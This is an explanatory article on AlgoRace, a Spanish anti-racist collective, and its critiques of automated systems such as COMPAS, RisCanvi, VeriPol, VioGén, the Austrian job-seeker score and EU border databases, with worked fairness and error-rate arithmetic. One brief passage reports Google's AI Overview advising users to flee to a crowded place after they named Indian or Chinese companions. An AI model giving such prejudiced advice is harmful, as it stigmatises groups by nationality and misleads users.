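# AlgoRace: the Spanish collective on AI, racism and algorithmic discrimination

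## Who AlgoRace is and how it explains algorithmic discrimination

AlgoRace is a Spanish collective that studies and contests the use of artificial intelligence (AI) and other automated systems on migrants and racialised people. The group uses "racialised" for people whom a society treats as belonging to a race and ranks lower because of it. Its full name, AlgoRace: (Des)Racializando la IA, means roughly "(de)racialising AI". Its coordinator, the journalist Youssef M. Ouled, says it began in October 2021. In *Hablar del racismo y la raza del algoritmo*, Ouled (2024) describes a mixed team of anti-racist activists, communicators and AI researchers who wanted to speak about AI from an anti-racist position, warn the public of its risks and take proposals to institutions.

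*Una introducción a la IA y la discriminación algorítmica para movimientos sociales* (Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero, 2022), the group's first report, credits five members. Ana Valdivia García, who researches AI and government at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Javier Sánchez Monedero, who works on AI at the University of Córdoba and is an associate of the Data Justice Lab in Cardiff, supplied the technical knowledge. Ouled and Paula Guerra Cáceres, who both came to AI from anti-racism, coordinated the work. Ouled also runs the anti-discrimination area of the organisation Rights International Spain. Guerra Cáceres writes newspaper columns on structural racism, meaning racial inequality that laws, institutions and routine practice produce regardless of what individuals intend. She was previously president of SOS Racismo Madrid, according to La Marea's article on the public launch,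 *AlgoRace, una herramienta contra el uso racista de la Inteligencia Artificial*. Isabel Muriedas Díez, who designed the report, had worked on communication campaigns with anti-racist organisations. Punt TIC, a Catalan public network for digital inclusion, counted six members in all, three racialised and three white.

AlgoRace calls itself an initiative or a project in its texts. Neither the credits of the 2022 report nor Ouled's essay gives a legal form or names a funder.

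The group has worked mostly through research, talks and alliances. At the end of May 2022 it held the Jornadas DAR, a conference on "democracy, algorithms and resistances", at the Canòdrom, a centre for democratic innovation in Barcelona. Its partners included Algorights, a network for public participation in AI, and the Catalan federation Lafede.cat. AlgoRace is still active. Punt TIC announced a talk by Guerra Cáceres on biometric control and migrants' rights for Thursday 23 October, probably in 2025. In March 2026 Ouled spoke for AlgoRace at the Mobile Social Congress, SETEM Catalunya's ethical alternative to the phone industry's Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. Xarxanet's *Decolonizing technology*, an account of that talk on a Catalan site for non-profit organisations, mentions a later AlgoRace report on VioGén, the Spanish system for monitoring cases of gender violence. It also describes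 a "Grupo Semilla" (seed group), in which anti-racist collectives organise workshops and campaigns together. Ouled also speaks publicly outside the collective, as in El Salto's *Youssef M. Ouled* (2026), a September interview about his book on racism and surveillance, *La frontera del azar*.

### Bias and discrimination

The 2022 report remains the fullest statement of AlgoRace's thinking. Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero wrote it for activists. They explain how automated systems work, describe cases from welfare, schools, policing, borders and search engines, and give their view of what makes such systems discriminatory. In the prologue, the collective claims some success in getting people who debate AI to talk about racism, and asks anti-racist movements to talk more about AI.

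Much of what they discuss is automated decision-making that is not AI in any strong sense. Their glossary defines an automated decision system as an automated process that uses data and algorithms to optimise a decision. A bank, for example, can write a rule by hand, such as refusing credit to anyone under 45. It can also assign points to each characteristic of a customer and add them up, or use machine learning to derive a rule from records of past borrowers and whether they repaid. Even the simple systems can do plenty of damage. In the 1980s the medical school of St George's Hospital in London automated part of its admissions, and by Ouled's account the program deducted up to 15 points from applicants who were not white and 3 from those with female names. Up to 60 people a year lost their chance of admission as a result.

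St George's is a clear case of algorithmic bias, which Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero define as an algorithm giving different results for different demographic groups, or for intersections of them. They use "algorithmic discrimination" for harm to a group caused by a technology together with its social and legal context. Fingerprint identification, they write, has no bias in itself against any group, but in the European Union it affects the rights and freedoms of migrants and racialised people differently from those of EU citizens. The EU's Dublin rules limit where migrants may go within Europe, and the authorities need a way to recognise people to enforce those rules. More accurate fingerprint readers would help them do so, which means that cutting the error rate, the engineer's usual remedy, leaves this harm unchanged or makes it worse.

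A critic can answer that the complaint is then about asylum law, and that calling it "algorithmic" adds little. Ouled seems to accept much of this. Xarxanet reports that at the 2026 congress he distinguished the prejudices that designers pass on to their tools from border technologies that exist to restrict movement, which he sees as a political decision, not bias. In such cases, the technology mainly allows an authority to apply a rule to far more people than its officers could check by hand.

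The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment used a system called SyRI (System Risk Indication) to link residents' records on work, property, education, pensions and debts, and to identify people at risk of committing fraud. The ministry used it mainly in low-income neighbourhoods. In a letter to the court, Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, compared this with sending inspectors to knock on every door in one district while leaving richer districts alone. The District Court of The Hague halted the system in February 2020. Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero argue that even if the profiling algorithm treated everyone in its data alike, using it in areas with many migrant and racialised residents was racial profiling. The discrimination lay in the choice of areas, and the ministry could have chosen others without changing the law or the code.

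AlgoRace's two accounts disagree about how much harm SyRI did. The 2022 text says no information was available on the number of false positives (people the system wrongly flagged). Ouled writes that most of its results were false positives, and that families faced prosecution, eviction and separation from their children as a result. He cites the same newspaper article on the court ruling that his colleagues had used. The harms he lists closely match those of the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, using a different risk model, wrongly pursued thousands of parents for fraud. He appears to have merged the two cases, so the passage is not good evidence about SyRI.

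### The Austrian job-seeker score

Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero use Austria's public employment service, the AMS, as an example of a system whose workings are open to view. The AMS had a model that estimated job-seekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. Group B, with moderate prospects, got priority for job-search help and training. Groups A (high) and C (low) got less, on the reasoning that support would make little difference to them. The government said people in group C needed another kind of help, and the AMS redirected them to an agency that deals with crises such as addiction, debt or family problems.

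The authors cut the 22 variables of the official formula down to a handful:

score = f(0.10 − 0.14 × woman − 0.13 × aged 30–49 − 0.70 × over 50 + 0.16 × EU state − 0.05 × third country + 0.28 × education + …)

Each variable is 1 if the description fits the person and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside education and the omitted terms, a woman over 50 from outside the EU gets 0.10 − 0.14 − 0.70 − 0.05 = −0.79, and a man under 30 from another EU state gets 0.10 + 0.16 = +0.26. The authors do not specify the function f. If it is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), which is the standard way to turn such a sum into a probability, the two probabilities are about 0.31 and 0.56.

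Age accounts for 0.70 of the 1.05 gap, origin for 0.21 and sex for 0.14. Austrian citizens are presumably the baseline, with neither origin term, and in that case a third-country national scores only 0.05 lower than an Austrian. The coefficients are therefore weaker evidence of a penalty on foreigners than the contrast between the two people suggests. Migrants were probably affected more by the rule that automatically put anyone with a fragmented work history into group C. That rule covered immigrants with no record of employment in Austria, as well as young people and women returning after maternity or care leave.

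The authors' more general argument concerns two uses of the same equation. A sociologist can read the −0.14 as a finding that, in the past data, women did worse than otherwise similar men, and some of that gap may well be discrimination by employers. An employment office that uses the equation to predict takes 0.14 off the score of the woman at the counter today because of what happened to other women, regardless of her own case. If she misses out on a training place because of the lower score, an old inequality has helped to produce a new one, and her longer unemployment may go into the data for the next version of the model.

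A deduction takes support away from her if she is near the boundary between B and C, but brings her more if she is near the boundary between A and B. The case for spending less on group C depends on how much a course or an adviser would change a person's chances, which the score doesn't estimate because it only forecasts who will find work. Somebody with poor prospects may gain a great deal from help. The AMS could also argue that ignoring sex and age would make the forecast less accurate, but accuracy alone would not justify spending less on group C.

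### COMPAS and the two kinds of fairness

Many people learned to think about algorithmic discrimination from COMPAS, an American tool that uses 137 questions and a person's criminal record to rate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to reoffend on a ten-level scale. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica compared its scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether people later reoffended, and Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero reproduce the results. COMPAS was right 61% of the time overall. Among those who did not reoffend, it had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

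AlgoRace's writers slightly overstate what these numbers show. The 2022 text says a Black prisoner was about twice as likely to be refused parole, but the figures describe COMPAS's labels, not judges' decisions. Ouled writes that white prisoners reoffended more often than Black prisoners after release, but the table doesn't give reoffending rates by race. It shows only that COMPAS had labeled a larger share of white reoffenders as lower risk.

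Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending whatever the person's race. That is also a reasonable idea of fairness, and it is compatible with ProPublica's figures. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend, so a flag indicates the same risk in both. In the first group, it flags 50 people, 30 of them correctly. The other 20 are among the 50 people who will not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, it flags 20 people, 12 of them correctly. The other 8 are among the 80 people who will not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 10%.

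The general relation is

false positive rate = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

where t is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and p the share of the whole group who reoffend. If t and v are equal across groups and p is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly (or never flags a reoffender at all). A designer can force the false positive rates together, but only by letting t or v drift apart. Better engineering narrows the conflict and does not remove it short of perfect prediction. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept.

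AlgoRace focuses on p, each group's recorded reoffending rate, which is calculated from court and police records. Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero point out that a police database reflects where officers patrol at least as much as where people commit crimes. Their other American example is PredPol, software that forecasts where crime will occur. Researchers compared its drug-crime forecasts for one city with estimates of where people used drugs, and found that the forecasts clustered in the neighbourhoods of racialised residents even though drug use was spread widely across the city. If heavier policing has inflated a group's recorded reoffending, a score can correspond to the same recorded rate for every race and still be wrong about whom it ranks as dangerous. Neither side's measure in the COMPAS dispute would reveal this error, because both treat the records as accurate. The argument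 does not establish how large the distortion is in Broward County, and Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero caution that the teams who audited COMPAS never saw its code or mathematical model.

### Looking past bias

Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero say the COMPAS affair started a necessary debate but narrowed it to gaps between percentages. Some kinds of exclusion can't be measured that way. For example, a company that filters job applications by machine may hold full records only for the applicants who passed. The authors also quote European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, which wants lawmakers to limit bias correction to the few uses it suits and stop treating it as the answer to discrimination.

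AlgoRace also describes harms that testing a system's output would not reveal. Many AI systems learn from examples that people label, often for very low pay. In Spain, workers who transcribed for Google what people said to their phones, most of them migrants or students, earned about €1,000 a month for days of more than eight hours, while a data scientist earned around €2,900. The labellers' judgements also become part of the systems. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, 6% of the people under the label "black" were white people in blackface, playing the Dutch character Zwarte Piet. AlgoRace also points to unequal power, since administrations apply these systems to benefit claimants, employers to staff and states to migrants, and seldom the other way round. It includes the physical harms of computing too, from lithium mining that dries out the salt flats of indigenous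 communities in the Atacama to electronic waste that ends up in Ghana.

AlgoRace's argument about power applies to nearly every case it describes. Its arguments about labelling and mining fit less well, because most of the systems it examined are classic, unsophisticated algorithms. AlgoRace concedes that simpler models often need no mass labelling, since the bank or agency already has the outcomes on file. The Austrian score, for example, is a sum of 22 variables, which takes very little electricity and doesn't require many annotators. Large language models do need mass labelling and far more electricity, but they weren't used to assess the job-seekers, defendants and benefit claimants in these cases. Combining these arguments gives AlgoRace a fuller account of the industry but makes its explanation of discrimination less exact.

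Explaining discrimination as an "asymmetry of power" also makes it harder to prove in court. A gap between error rates gives a claimant a number to cite, and sometimes there is a legal threshold to compare it with. Under the American four-fifths rule, an employer comes under suspicion when one group's selection rate falls below 80% of another's. "Asymmetry of power" has no threshold, and a defendant can always blame the harm on the law, the budget or history. The court cases in the 2022 text give mixed evidence on whether claimants need such numbers. British campaigners challenged a Home Office tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, arguing that it marked African applicants red more often. That is an argument about bias, and the Home Office stopped using the tool in 2020. A Dutch court ruled against SyRI with no error rates on record. However, SyRI's opponents relied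 on privacy as well as discrimination, and in the passage AlgoRace quotes, the court tied the risk of stigma to the vast quantity of data the system collected, so the case did not rest on a broad theory of discrimination alone.

AlgoRace's authors are inconsistent about who or what discriminates. They conclude that institutions, and through them society, discriminate and AI does not, but also that AI discriminates beyond code and data. The same disagreement appears in The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026), where Patrick Charlier, director of the Belgian equality body Unia, says that AI can be racist, and the computer scientist Hugues Bersini replies that racism requires feelings or intentions, which AI lacks. AlgoRace's glossary offers a way to resolve this disagreement. It attributes the harm to the technology and its context together, which does not require the machine itself to be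 racist, and it keeps responsibility with the people who commission and run the system.

AlgoRace often says that AI is not artificial, because it depends on minerals, water and human labour, and not intelligent, because it cannot reason. Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero compared it with a pocket calculator in 2022, and Ouled made the same point about ChatGPT two years later. By late 2026 AI models prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians and finish long programming jobs on their own, so the claim that AI cannot reason no longer holds. AlgoRace's case about discrimination does not depend on that claim. A bank's one-line age rule can discriminate without reasoning, and a system that reasons well can still serve an unjust purpose or repeat a prejudice. Capoccia (2026), in *L’IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali*, reports that in August 2026 users of Google's AI Overview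 typed "I am alone with" followed by a nationality. When the word was "Indian" or "Chinese", the answer advised them to move at once to a crowded public place. Users collected and posted these examples, which do not show how often this happens.

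## Its criticism of automated decisions in Spanish public services

The simplest Spanish system on AlgoRace's list is an online simulator for the Ingreso Mínimo Vital, the national minimum income. Spain's ministry for inclusion and social security runs it, and people enter their details to see whether they qualify. It is a decision tree, in which each answer determines the next branch until a result appears. When Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero consulted it in October 2022, its first two questions filtered people by migration status. The benefit normally requires a year's residence in Spain. The rules allow exceptions, such as for trips of a certain length, but the simulator seemed to leave them out.

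The ministry can easily reply that officials assess the real application and the simulator decides nothing, which AlgoRace partly concedes. AlgoRace worries that people entitled to the money, especially migrants, will see a negative result and never apply. That is plausible but hard to check, because people who give up at that point leave no refused application to count, and AlgoRace offers no estimate. The remedy would cost little, since a programmer could add the missing exceptions.

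### RisCanvi

Catalonia's Department of Justice introduced RisCanvi ("risk change") in its prisons in 2009. Staff interview a prisoner and rate criminal, biographical, social, medical and psychological factors. A short screening version comes before the full one, which has 43 factors. The program then separately rates the risk of self-harm, violence inside the prison, breaking the terms of the sentence, reoffending, and violent reoffending as low, medium or high. The department has responded to critics that RisCanvi is only advisory. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* confirms that professionals make the final decision and may disagree with the program, but adds that they seem to agree with it in the great majority of cases.

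Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero, citing a Catalan government study, write that 94.6% of RisCanvi's high-risk cases are false positives. A percentage like this can mean either the share of people who will not reoffend that the tool flags, or the share of flagged people who will not reoffend. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 prisoners will reoffend, and a tool flags 30 of them along with 190 of the 950 who will not. Its false positive rate is 20% (190 of 950), but 86% of the people it flags are wrongly flagged (190 of 220). The second figure is so high because reoffenders are rare, so even a modest error rate among the other 950 produces many more wrong flags than correct ones.

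AlgoRace's wording fits the second meaning, and so does the study it cites. *Estudio de la reincidencia en las excarcelaciones de alto riesgo (2010-2013)* (Capdevila, Ferrer and colleagues, 2017) followed 365 people who left Catalan prisons without first passing through an open regime or parole, and whom RisCanvi had rated at high risk of violent reoffending. Following such a group makes it possible to count how many flagged people did not reoffend. The 94.6% figure is best treated as unconfirmed, because the study's abstract does not give it and no whole number of people out of 365 comes to 94.6%. If the figure is from this study, it must describe some other group.

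An earlier Catalan study, from 2014, gives firmer support to the general complaint, although the press reported it confusingly. According to El País (2021), 77% of the prisoners whom RisCanvi had rated medium or high risk went on to reoffend. El Periódico (2021) adds that RisCanvi had wrongly flagged 42.7% of those who did not reoffend, and that 4.6% of the people it rated low risk did reoffend. All three figures can be true together only if about 59% of the whole group reoffended. If 77% is instead the share of *reoffenders* whom RisCanvi had flagged, the reoffending rate is a more believable 11%, and only about 18% of the flagged people reoffended. *Errores conceptuales en la estimación de riesgo de reincidencia* (Martínez Garay, 2016) discusses this study and warns against confusing the share of flagged people who reoffend with the share of reoffenders who were flagged.

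Carlos Castillo, a researcher at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, told El País that RisCanvi scores 0.7 on a standard measure of ranking, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one prisoner who will reoffend and one who won't, it ranks the first as riskier about 70% of the time. People given the same 43 items did about as well, so the weakness is largely due to the difficulty of the task. Four wrong warnings in five may be tolerable if staff respond to a high score with more treatment, but not if they respond by refusing leave or parole.

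The Catalan government later paid for an outside audit, Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), which gives the error rates when only a "high" rating counts as a warning. For violent reoffending, the full version wrongly flagged 9.9% of those who did not reoffend and missed 72.3% of those who did. Dribia puts reoffending at around 5%. At that rate, about 87% of people rated high would not go on to commit a violent crime, which is near the level AlgoRace complained of. Dribia also found that the cut-offs limit wrong high ratings but, as a result, miss most reoffenders. AlgoRace's account omits this finding, which complicates the picture of a tool that classifies people as dangerous too readily.

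The audit only partly supports AlgoRace's criticism on nationality. Dribia found no serious discriminatory bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. The screening version made more errors for foreigners in predicting both general and violent reoffending. It also more often underestimated the risk of self-harm among foreigners, women and people under 30, which could leave prisoners without help they need. Ouled objects to RisCanvi using nationality as a factor at all, and equal error rates would not resolve that objection.

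In his 2024 essay, Ouled also complains that secrecy makes external audits impossible. Dribia had already carried out one by the time the essay appeared, but the audit's findings support much of his complaint. The software had no documentation, and any query or change depended on one consultant at an outside supplier. Dribia recommended publishing the code and anonymised data, checking accuracy and bias at least every six months, and replacing the model. Its own trial model could increase the share of reoffenders identified by 10 to 20 percentage points without raising the false positive rate.

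AlgoRace also objects that RisCanvi was not built for white-collar crime and gives low ratings to people who commit it. A low rating for violence may well be right for an embezzler, but the objection is stronger where the same rating speeds up release, because a tool designed around violence then favours white-collar offenders.

Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* reported in February 2025 that the Catalan government would update the algorithm that year. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022, a better model would have made no difference to the 5,785 who had no valid assessment at the time. Either staff had not assessed them or their assessments had expired after six months.

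### VeriPol

The Spanish National Police introduced VeriPol in 2018 to detect reports of robberies that never happened, which people often file to defraud an insurer. It used the text of a report to estimate the probability that the story was false. *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018) describes how the researchers built it. An officer with long experience of interrogation spent two years sorting robbery reports from 2015 and discarded many that were uncertain, leaving 534 he judged true and 588 he judged false. The researchers counted words and grammatical features, dropped words too rare to be reliable, and fitted a weighted sum much like the Austrian job-seeker score. The words "lawyer", "insurance" and "helmet" raise the estimated probability that a report is false, while "bus", "neighbour"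 and "doctor" lower it.

Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero object that VeriPol learned one policeman's perceptions. They cite the wrong figure for its agreement with him, the 83.54% of false reports that they say it classified correctly. The correct figure is the 91.5% accuracy that Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues obtained by testing the model on his 1,122 reports, each time leaving the tested report out of the training data. Two other expert officers, given 659 of the same reports, matched the labels only 76% and 73% of the time. The designers present this as proof that VeriPol beats human experts, but it is equally compatible with AlgoRace's view that the model had learned to imitate one officer with whom other experts often disagreed.

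The 83.54% comes from a pilot in Murcia and Málaga in June 2017. It is the share of complainants who confessed when police questioned them after VeriPol had given their reports a high probability of being false. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues call this a lower bound on VeriPol's precision, since some liars may not have confessed. That holds only if nobody confessed falsely, and officers who have just seen a high score are not neutral interviewers. The counts are also inconsistent. The manuscript gives 64 closed cases in the text and 80 in a table, and neither total yields 83.54% for any whole number of people questioned. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues compare the pilot with the usual number of cases closed in June, but in the pilot two visiting specialists supervised the work and the police ran every open robbery case of 2017 through the program. Some of the increase in closed cases would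 probably have happened without any software.

AlgoRace doesn't point out that, here too, most flags could be wrong if false reports are rare. More than half of the reports in VeriPol's test were false, whereas police had proved only 3.98% of Spanish robbery reports false in 2015. If 40 reports in 1,000 were false, then at the error rates in the designers' test VeriPol would flag 37 of them and about 94 honest ones, so some 70% of the people flagged would be telling the truth. The designers argue that the true share of false reports is far higher, because most robberies stay unsolved and the police department most successful at detecting false reports had found 57.68% of its reports to be false. At that rate, more than nine in ten flags would be right. But an unsolved robbery is not evidence that the report was false, and the department that detects the most false reports is unlikely to be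 typical.

AlgoRace implies a racial problem by listing "negro" (black) among the words that made a report look false and "chino" (Chinese) among those that made it look true. The first example doesn't support this, because Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues explain that "black" refers to clothes. They removed the names of provinces and regions from the model to avoid bias, but kept "Chinese" and a word they translate as "brunette/dark-skinned", both of which count towards a report being true. They treat the latter as the sort of detail about an attacker that honest victims give. If so, describing the attacker as dark made the model slightly more likely to class a report as true, though the word may often have referred to hair.

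A complainant who spoke little Spanish could easily end up with a report that was short or full of "could not see" or "cannot recall", and the program scored such reports as less credible. Several police officers told AlgorithmWatch, for its article *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, that they write the reports in their own words, so the score also depended on how much care the officer took. Fieke Jansen of the Data Justice Lab warned in the same article that the program might pick up on language typical of particular groups, but nobody has published a test of this.

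The Interior Ministry told AlgorithmWatch that VeriPol was a complementary tool, that its use depended on officers' expertise, and that police recorded a complaint as false only once the complainant admitted it. But many officers had no training in it, and some thought it inaccurate. Police ran 49,702 complaints through it in 2019 but only 3,762 in 2022, the year AlgoRace described it as in use in stations across the country. Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol, its star AI* (2025) revealed that police stopped using it on 21 October 2024. The ministry said this was because the results were not valid in court. Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public bodies, notes that the decision came weeks after University of Valencia researchers published a highly critical assessment, and three months after the publication of the EU AI Act, which classes polygraphs as high-risk.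 The decline in use may have mattered as much as the assessment or the Act.

### Violence against women

The Basque police, the Ertzaintza, use a 20-item scale called the EPV-R to estimate the risk of serious violence by a partner. The items cover the state of the relationship, the violence so far, the man's jealousy, drinking or mental health, and the woman's fear of being killed. Courts receive a report that rates the risk as low, moderate or high and helps them decide on protection.

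AlgoRace objects to the first item, on the aggressor's origin. Ouled draws on a 2023 El Salto article by Naiara Bellio, a journalist who collaborates with the group. A chief inspector in Getxo told Bellio that the item applied when people's culture has a different idea of couples from the European one. Ouled concludes that the scale links violence against women to supposed cultural differences. The inspector's explanation strongly supports this conclusion, because it treats a man's country of birth as evidence of his beliefs about women.

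A designer could offer a better defence: if foreign origin went with severe violence in past cases, leaving it out might mean missing women in danger. That argument would need figures showing that origin still predicts anything once the other 19 answers are known. Ouled reports no such figures and doesn't say how many points the item carries. An extra point for foreign origin may bring heavier restrictions for a migrant man and more protection for his partner, but it doesn't help a woman whose equally violent partner was born in Spain.

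Outside Catalonia and the Basque Country, police have used the Interior Ministry's VioGén system since 2007. Officers enter details about the woman, the alleged aggressor and his record, and VioGén estimates the risk of further violence. The level of police protection depends on this estimate. The system began with 20 items and later grew to as many as 65 indicators. The ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. With VioGén, the worse error is usually to rate a woman as safe who is then attacked, so the criticism that fits RisCanvi can't be applied unchanged.

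*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), an assessment by a team of lawyers and mathematicians, considers that only one of VioGén, RisCanvi and VeriPol strictly meets the EU AI Act's definition of AI. That system is VeriPol, which the police abandoned.

### Two cases from Civio

Civio brought the most important Spanish court case on such software. It concerned BOSCO, the program that checks whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. Civio found that BOSCO was turning down people who met the conditions and asked for the source code. The government refused, and lower courts upheld the refusal. In September 2025 the Supreme Court recognised Civio's right to see the code. BOSCO applies written rules, so anyone with the code can compare it line by line with the regulation. The minimum-income simulator would need the same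 check. To audit a statistical model such as RisCanvi, an auditor needs both the code and records of what prisoners did after they were assessed.

Civio also raised the clearest recent case of racial bias in the ordinary sense. *¿Lunar o cáncer?* (2025) reports that the Basque Country had spent €1.6 million on Quantus Skin, an algorithm for detecting skin cancer, and was preparing to introduce it in its health centres. The algorithm misidentifies one melanoma in three, and its developer, a subsidiary of the insurer Asisa, trained it only on white patients. Specialists called the results "poor" and "dangerous". The errors affect every patient, but for those with dark skin the training also gave no basis for trusting the result at all. Training on more varied images would remedy this second problem, whereas more varied data would not fix a questionnaire item about a man's culture.

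### Whose investigations they were

AlgoRace did little original research on these systems and is open about this in its 2022 text. Its account of VeriPol comes from the designers' paper. For RisCanvi, it relies on the Catalan government's study, reporting by La Vanguardia, and academic work, co-written by Castillo, that examined bias by nationality and age. For VioGén, it cites an external audit by Fundación Éticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms. The foundation also keeps public entries on other systems, including *e-Riscanvi* and one on VeriPol in which it repeats the 91% success rate.

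Neither Civio's article on the end of VeriPol nor Dribia's summary of its RisCanvi audit mentions AlgoRace. Civio's article draws on AlgorithmWatch's figures and the Valencia assessment. Civio had also spent two years trying to get documents from the ministry. When Spain's transparency council ordered their release in October 2023, the ministry sent links to press releases. Ouled claims that AlgoRace has influence over border technology and a voice in AI policy, but does not claim that it helped change any of the systems described here.

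AlgoRace is not entirely separate from the investigators. Bellio, who wrote the AlgorithmWatch article on VeriPol and the El Salto article on the EPV-R, has worked with AlgoRace on research into public administrations' use of algorithms, according to her AlgorithmWatch biography. The group's more visible role has been presenting such findings, in reports and talks, to people who would not read an audit. Its slips with numbers matter more as a result, because an activist who repeats the 83.54% or the 94.6% to an official may be talking to someone who has read the original.

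## Its campaigns on border databases and facial recognition

AlgoRace's first target was a plan for biometric checks on non-EU citizens entering Ceuta and Melilla, two Spanish cities on the North African coast that have the EU's only land borders with Africa. The Spanish government announced the checks at the end of 2021, when AlgoRace was only a few weeks old. According to Pressenza, the interior minister, Fernando Grande-Marlaska, had promised €4.1 million for border technology there in 2019. In 2020 the government set up a commission of ministries and the intelligence service to speed up the work. Morocco had closed its side of the border during the pandemic, and La Marea's *Medio centenar de entidades se oponen al reconocimiento facial en la frontera* describes the government as rushing to get the system running before the crossings reopened. Spain also wanted to end the exemption that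 let people from the nearby Moroccan cities of Nador and Tetuán enter without a visa.

### What the databases do to a person who crosses

A Moroccan who applies for a short-stay visa gives ten fingerprints and a photograph, which go into the Visa Information System (VIS). The VIS records refusals as well as grants, so the next consulate will see any earlier refusal. At the border, an officer uses the fingerprints to confirm that the traveller is the visa holder. The officer also searches the Schengen Information System (SIS), where European police and immigration authorities post alerts on people and objects. Each alert specifies the action to take, such as refusing entry or making an arrest. Since March 2023 the SIS has also held orders to leave the EU. Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero list DNA among the data in the SIS, but EU law allows DNA profiles only in alerts on missing people.

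The Entry/Exit System (EES) records the traveller's face and the date and place of crossing, in place of a passport stamp. It also takes four fingerprints from visitors who need no visa, unless they are under 12. The system counts the days each person has spent in the Schengen area, where the usual limit is 90 in any 180, and lists those who overstay. It keeps records for three years, or five if it has no record of an exit. Border, visa and immigration officials can consult it, as can police investigating terrorism or serious crime. AlgoRace's 2022 text described the EES as covering nationals of countries whose citizens need visas, but the system covers nearly all short-stay visitors from outside the EU.

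People who climb the fence or swim round it do not pass through an EES terminal. The Guardia Civil, the militarised police force that guards the perimeter, can immediately return people it catches there. *Digital technologies for migration control at the Spanish southern border* (Bellio, Lancho Bances and colleagues, 2024) quotes the 2021 Constitutional Court judgment that allows this. People returned this way are not recorded in Eurodac, the EU's asylum fingerprint database, because states must register only the irregular crossers they do not turn back. Anyone who stays gives ten fingerprints. If they match a record from another EU country, that country may have to take the person back and decide the asylum claim. Police can also search Eurodac under certain conditions.

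In 2022 Valdivia García and Sánchez Monedero warned that the European Commission wanted to lower the minimum age for Eurodac from 14 to six and add facial recognition. A 2024 regulation, which applies from June 2026, requires fingerprints and a facial image from the age of six. A 2021 revision of the VIS rules also lowers the fingerprinting age for visa applicants from 12 to six.

ETIAS, the fifth system, is a travel permit for people who need no visa, such as Britons and Americans, so it would not apply to most Moroccans. Applicants give their name, address, education, occupation and nationality, and a program compares the answers with police databases and a list of risk indicators. Under the regulation, staff of Frontex, the EU border agency, confirm that a match is genuine and the country responsible makes the decision, although AlgoRace says Frontex officers decide on the people the program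 flags. The regulation forbids indicators that reveal race or ethnic origin but allows nationality, which can serve as a rough substitute for either.

Both systems have missed the dates AlgoRace reported in 2022, when official estimates had the EES starting in May 2023 and ETIAS in November 2023. The EU began introducing the EES in stages on 12 October 2025 and set April 2026 for full operation. El Estrecho Digital's *Los puertos de Algeciras y Almería coordinan la aplicación del sistema europeo* (2026) shows that the port of Almería was still preparing to start in September. ETIAS has no launch date. Corry (2026), in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, blames technical failures in the EES, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, wrote in October that a launch before the end of the year was unlikely.

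### The manifesto and the motion

AlgoRace, Lafede.cat and Algorights responded to the government's announcement by creating a network called Fronteras Digitales (digital borders), which published a manifesto. La Marea counted about fifty supporting groups in early 2022, which is a lot for a collective a few months old. They included Oxfam Intermón, SOS Racismo, the human-rights organisation Irídia and unions of street vendors. Ouled later wrote of nearly a hundred groups, possibly because more had signed by then.

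The signatories wanted the EU to abolish its smart-borders project. They also asked for outside audits of the code and a say for the people affected. These demands make sense as a fallback, though an audit can lend approval to a system its critics want to remove. Guerra Cáceres told La Marea that governments would blame the machine and use the apparent cleanliness of mathematics to hide racist policy. She also feared that faulty recognition would lead to false accusations of terrorism.

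According to La Marea, Judith Membrives of Lafede.cat relied on a finding by the US standards institute, NIST, that facial recognition fails in up to 10% of cases for people who are not white. NIST's main study of the question, from 2019, instead found that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The 10% figure may be a garbled version of this. How much these multiples matter depends on the algorithm's underlying error rate, because a hundred times a tiny rate can still be small, and NIST found that the algorithms differed widely.

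How much such errors matter depends on the kind of search. When a border terminal compares a face with the one stored for the same passport, it makes a single comparison. When it looks for an unknown person in a whole database, the expected number of false matches is

expected false matches = N × f

where N is the number of records and f the chance of a false match in each comparison. The EU is building a shared biometric matching service that could hold more than 400 million people. With an invented f of one in a billion, a search through 400 million faces would produce 0.4 false matches on average, so roughly one search in three would turn up at least one stranger. If f were ten times higher for one group, each of its members would bring up about four. Combining faces with several fingerprints reduces the problem a great deal. Guerra Cáceres's fear therefore applies to searches against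 police alerts, and much less to the routine check that the person at the desk is the holder of the passport.

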